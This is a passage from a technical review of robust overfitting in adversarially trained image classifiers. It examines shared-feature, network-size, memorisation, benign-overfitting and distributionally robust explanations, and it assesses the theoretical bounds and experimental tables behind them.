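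The explanation also fits a known remedy, knowledge distillation, in which a network learns from the probabilities that another network assigns. An image of a car may then come with some probability for "truck", so removing every feature the classes share no longer lowers the loss. Wei and colleagues cite an increase in robust accuracy from 41% to 48% with this method. In their own test, the similarity between classes hardly changed from the best epoch to the last.

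All this evidence is correlational, since distillation changes more than the use of shared features. The proposed mechanism also has a gap. If shared features help against attacks on new images, they should also help against attacks on training images, so discarding them should reduce training accuracy unless something else replaces them. Wei and colleagues suggest that the network memorises the training images and their attacked versions. Their explanation therefore depends on memorisation, which may partly cause the loss of shared features.

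### Network size

Li and co-authors argued in 2022 that a network can be large enough to fit attacked training data and still be far too small to withstand attacks on new data. A short construction (derived here) shows how the network sizes needed for these two tasks can differ.

Suppose $N$ locations $u$, more than $2\epsilon$ apart in the maximum norm, are each given a random label $+1$ or $-1$. The data point at $u$ is $(u,h)$, where $h$ has the same sign as the label and $|h|<\epsilon$. A linear classifier that uses only $h$ makes no errors on clean data, but an attacker can set $h$ to zero. A robust classifier must therefore recover the label from $u$ alone, which means storing $N$ arbitrary labels. A class of networks that can do this for every choice of labels has VC dimension at least $N$. The corners of a cube provide $2^{d-1}$ locations, and the VC dimension of standard networks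 grows only polynomially with the number of weights, so the required size is exponential in $d$. Fitting $n$ attacked training points is much easier, because the network has to store only $n$ locations, which takes about $nd$ numbers.

The construction doesn't show that image classifiers need such sizes, because real image classes are not arbitrary labels on the corners of a cube. Size did help in experiments by Rice and colleagues, where robust test error eventually fell as networks got wider, both at the best epoch and at the end of training. But at every width, the error was clearly higher at the end than at the best epoch. The network has the same number of weights at both points, so its size cannot be what prevents the final network from doing better.

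### Memorised neighbourhoods

Li and Li's classifier, described in the first section, is accurate on natural data and corrects its answers only within $\epsilon$ of each training point. If training moves a network towards this solution, robust training error falls and clean error stays low, but new images are no better protected against attack. The results on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in the first table fit this pattern, as clean error improves slightly while robust error gets worse.

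Adversarially trained networks are far from the extreme case of being robust only at their training points. Liu and colleagues attacked fully trained CIFAR-10 networks with several budgets, and the error rose from 15% without an attack to 34% at 4/255, 46% at 6/255 and 57% at 8/255. A network in the extreme case would fail under much weaker attacks. The trained networks are also robust on many new images, but often over a shorter distance than the attack used in training.

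The construction proves that a network can memorise in this way, but not that gradient descent leads it to do so. It also doesn't explain why robust test error falls for the first 100 epochs. On ImageNet, clean error rose together with robust error, so robust overfitting doesn't always preserve clean accuracy.

### Overfitting that does no harm

Fitting the attacked training data almost perfectly does not always lead to a large gap. Earlier work had proved this for linear models and two-layer networks, and *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to a simplified vision transformer. A vision transformer splits an image into patches and uses a mechanism called attention to set each patch's weight. The simplified version has one attention layer followed by a fixed linear layer.

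In the artificial data, one patch of each image contains one of two perpendicular signal vectors of length $\|\mu\|$, depending on the label. The other patches contain only Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ per coordinate. If a patch has $d$ coordinates, the signal-to-noise ratio is $\text{SNR}=\|\mu\|/(\sigma\sqrt d)$. The attacker may move each patch by a Euclidean distance of up to $\epsilon$.

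Let $\eta$ be the robust training loss that training should reach, and $m$ the width of the attention layer. The theorem covers two cases:

- If $n\,\text{SNR}^2$ exceeds a constant and $\epsilon$ is at most of order $\|\mu\|/\log m$, attention learns to favour the signal.
- If $n\,\text{SNR}^2$ is at least of order $1/\eta$ and $\epsilon$ is larger, up to a constant times $\|\mu\|$, attention stays almost uniform and the network behaves like a linear model.

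In both cases, the robust training loss falls to $\eta$, and with high probability

$$R(f_\epsilon)\le\exp\!\Big(-C\,\frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\sigma^2}\Big(1-\frac{\epsilon}{\|\mu\|}\Big)^2\Big)$$

for the 0–1 loss. The clean error satisfies the same bound with $\epsilon=0$.

The constant in the second case must be below 0.71, because an attacker with a budget of $\|\mu\|/\sqrt2$ can move both signals to their midpoint, where no classifier does better than random guessing. Zhang and colleagues prove a weaker limit, that the robust error is at least 25% once $\epsilon$ reaches $\|\mu\|$.

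The theorem also requires a small step size, small initial weights and very high dimensions. Up to logarithmic factors, $m$ must be at least $n^2/\eta^2$ and $d$ at least $n^2m/\eta^2$, so $d$ must be at least $n^4/\eta^4$. For 50,000 images, $n^4$ is about $6\times10^{18}$, while a patch of four by four colour pixels has 48 coordinates. In such high dimensions, the noise in one image is almost perpendicular to the noise in any other, so the network can memorise each image's noise with little effect on its predictions for new images. With so few samples relative to $d$, the condition on $n\,\text{SNR}^2$ also requires the signal to be far larger than the noise in any single direction.

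The experiments used 2 to 22 training samples with 1,024 coordinates per patch, and an attack budget of 5% of the signal's length. These settings do not meet the conditions on dimension either, at least with the constants set to 1, but the boundary between high and low robust accuracy still followed a curve of constant $n\,\text{SNR}^2$, as predicted. Similar boundaries appeared when Zhang and colleagues added noise to MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet images. Whether overfitting is harmful thus seems to depend on the strength of the signal relative to the noise and the attack. These results do not imply that unmodified photographs satisfy the conditions for harmless overfitting.

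### Does distributional training close the gap?

In *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested an existing version of Wasserstein DRO of order 1 on deep networks and found the same overfitting as in adversarial training. This happened even though a Wasserstein adversary shares one budget across all samples, which might make it harder for a network to memorise separate neighbourhoods. They attribute the overfitting to sampling error, which a fixed attack radius does not account for, and add a second budget $\gamma$ for this error.

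The adversary first moves the sample to a distribution $Q''$ with $W_p(P_n,Q'')\le\rho$. It may then choose any $Q'$ whose relative entropy satisfies $H(Q''\|Q')\le\gamma$. The second step can change how often each kind of example occurs. Write $R_n^{\rho,\gamma}(f)$ for the resulting worst-case risk. For any extra radius $r>0$, let $\delta=(r/(D+1))^p$, where $D$ is the diameter of the data space, and let $m(\delta)$ be the number of balls of radius $\delta$ needed to cover that space. Liu and colleagues prove that

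$$R(f_\epsilon)\le R_n^{\epsilon+r,\gamma}(f)\quad\text{for all }f\in\mathcal F$$

with probability at least $1-e^{-n\gamma}(4/\delta)^{m(\delta)}$.

A simple argument shows why the two budgets work together. Suppose the data space is divided into small cells, separately for each label. Let $Q''$ give each cell the same share of the mass as the sample does, but spread that mass within the cell as $P$ does. Turning $P_n$ into $Q''$ then moves mass only within cells, which the transport budget covers. The relative entropy between $Q''$ and $P$ depends only on the errors in the cell shares, which the entropy budget covers. Applying the same attack to $Q''$ and $P$ adds at most $\epsilon$ to the transport distance and cannot increase the relative entropy. The entropy budget also corrects the class proportions, which avoids the earlier problem with fixed labels.

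The number of cells makes the guarantee uninformative for images. The failure probability is below 1 only if $\gamma>m(\delta)\log(4/\delta)/n$. Liu and colleagues argue that $m(\delta)$ is manageable because CIFAR-10 has an intrinsic dimension of about 26. But treating the images as a 26-dimensional cube of side 1, with $r=8/255$, $p=1$ and the maximum norm, gives an $m(\delta)$ of about $10^{39}$. With 50,000 images, $\gamma$ would have to exceed $10^{35}$. Even a much smaller $\gamma$ makes the bound trivial, since the adversary can place a share $1-e^{-\gamma}$ of the mass wherever the loss is highest. That share is 9.5% at $\gamma=0.1$, the value used in the experiments, and 99.3% at $\gamma=5$.

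The training algorithm uses a milder adversary than the one in the theorem. It attacks the images in each batch and then gives more weight to those with a high loss, but it never places probability mass away from the attacked images. The training loss can therefore be lower than the theorem's worst-case risk.

In 2023, Bennouna and co-authors combined relative entropy with a different distance. According to Liu and colleagues, this method amounts to pointwise adversarial training with a similar reweighting when the training data is uncorrupted. The table gives robust test errors at the best epoch and at the end of training, under PGD attacks with a budget of 8/255.

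| Training method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, wider network | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 47.1% → 54.8% | 44.4% → 51.2% | 70.6% → 78.1% |
| Wasserstein DRO, order 1 | 46.8% → 53.4% | 44.2% → 51.0% | 70.7% → 77.9% |
| Bennouna and co-authors | 48.8% → 52.7% | 47.6% → 51.6% | 71.7% → 78.9% |
| Liu and colleagues | 48.1% → 51.4% | 46.1% → 48.7% | 71.1% → 76.9% |

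Wasserstein DRO overfits almost as much as adversarial training, so sharing the budget makes little difference. Adding the entropy budget lowers the final error by another 1 to 2 points and roughly halves the rise on CIFAR-10, though the rise is smaller partly because the best epoch is worse. In all three columns, plain adversarial training with early stopping has a robust error 4 to 6 points lower than the new method's final error. The best epochs in the table were chosen on the test set, but in Rice and colleagues' experiment, choosing the epoch with held-out data raised the error by only 0.2 points.

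A larger entropy budget reduces overfitting further but lowers clean accuracy, from 84.8% at $\gamma=0$ to 80.4% at $\gamma=0.2$. Liu and colleagues also tested smaller attacks, because their theorem assumes a training budget somewhat larger than the test budget. Under AutoAttack, their method beat adversarial training by 2.4 points at the full budget of 8/255, but by only 0.6 points at 4/255. The improvement was thus smallest where the training budget exceeded the test budget most, so the experiment gives little evidence that the theorem explains it.

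### What an adequate bound would have to predict

The rise in robust error during training rules out any explanation based only on the model class, the sample size and the attack budget. These are the same at epochs 100 and 200, so a covering-number or VC bound has the same value at both. A bound that explains the rise must depend on the trained weights or on the course of training.

It must also treat clean and attacked data differently, because the two test errors can move in opposite directions. The PAC-Bayes bound in the previous section depends on the trained weights, but its complexity term is the same with and without an attack.

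The gap also depends on the attack budget $\epsilon$. Wei and colleagues found only mild overfitting at $\epsilon = 2/255$ and much more at $8/255$. This agrees with stability bounds, which predict that the gap grows with both the budget and the number of training steps. But the $\epsilon$-dependent term in these bounds does not shrink as the sample grows, whereas in practice large amounts of good data greatly reduce overfitting.

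Bounds of order $\sqrt{k/n}$ get worse as networks grow, although sufficiently wide networks have lower robust test errors. To explain the measured gap, a bound would also have to depend on the training labels, because soft labels reduce overfitting even when the images stay the same.

Zhang and colleagues' bound passes one of these tests, because its factor $(1-\epsilon/\|\mu\|)^2$ separates robust error from clean error. To apply the bound to photographs, one would need to know what corresponds to the signal and how large an attack that signal can withstand.
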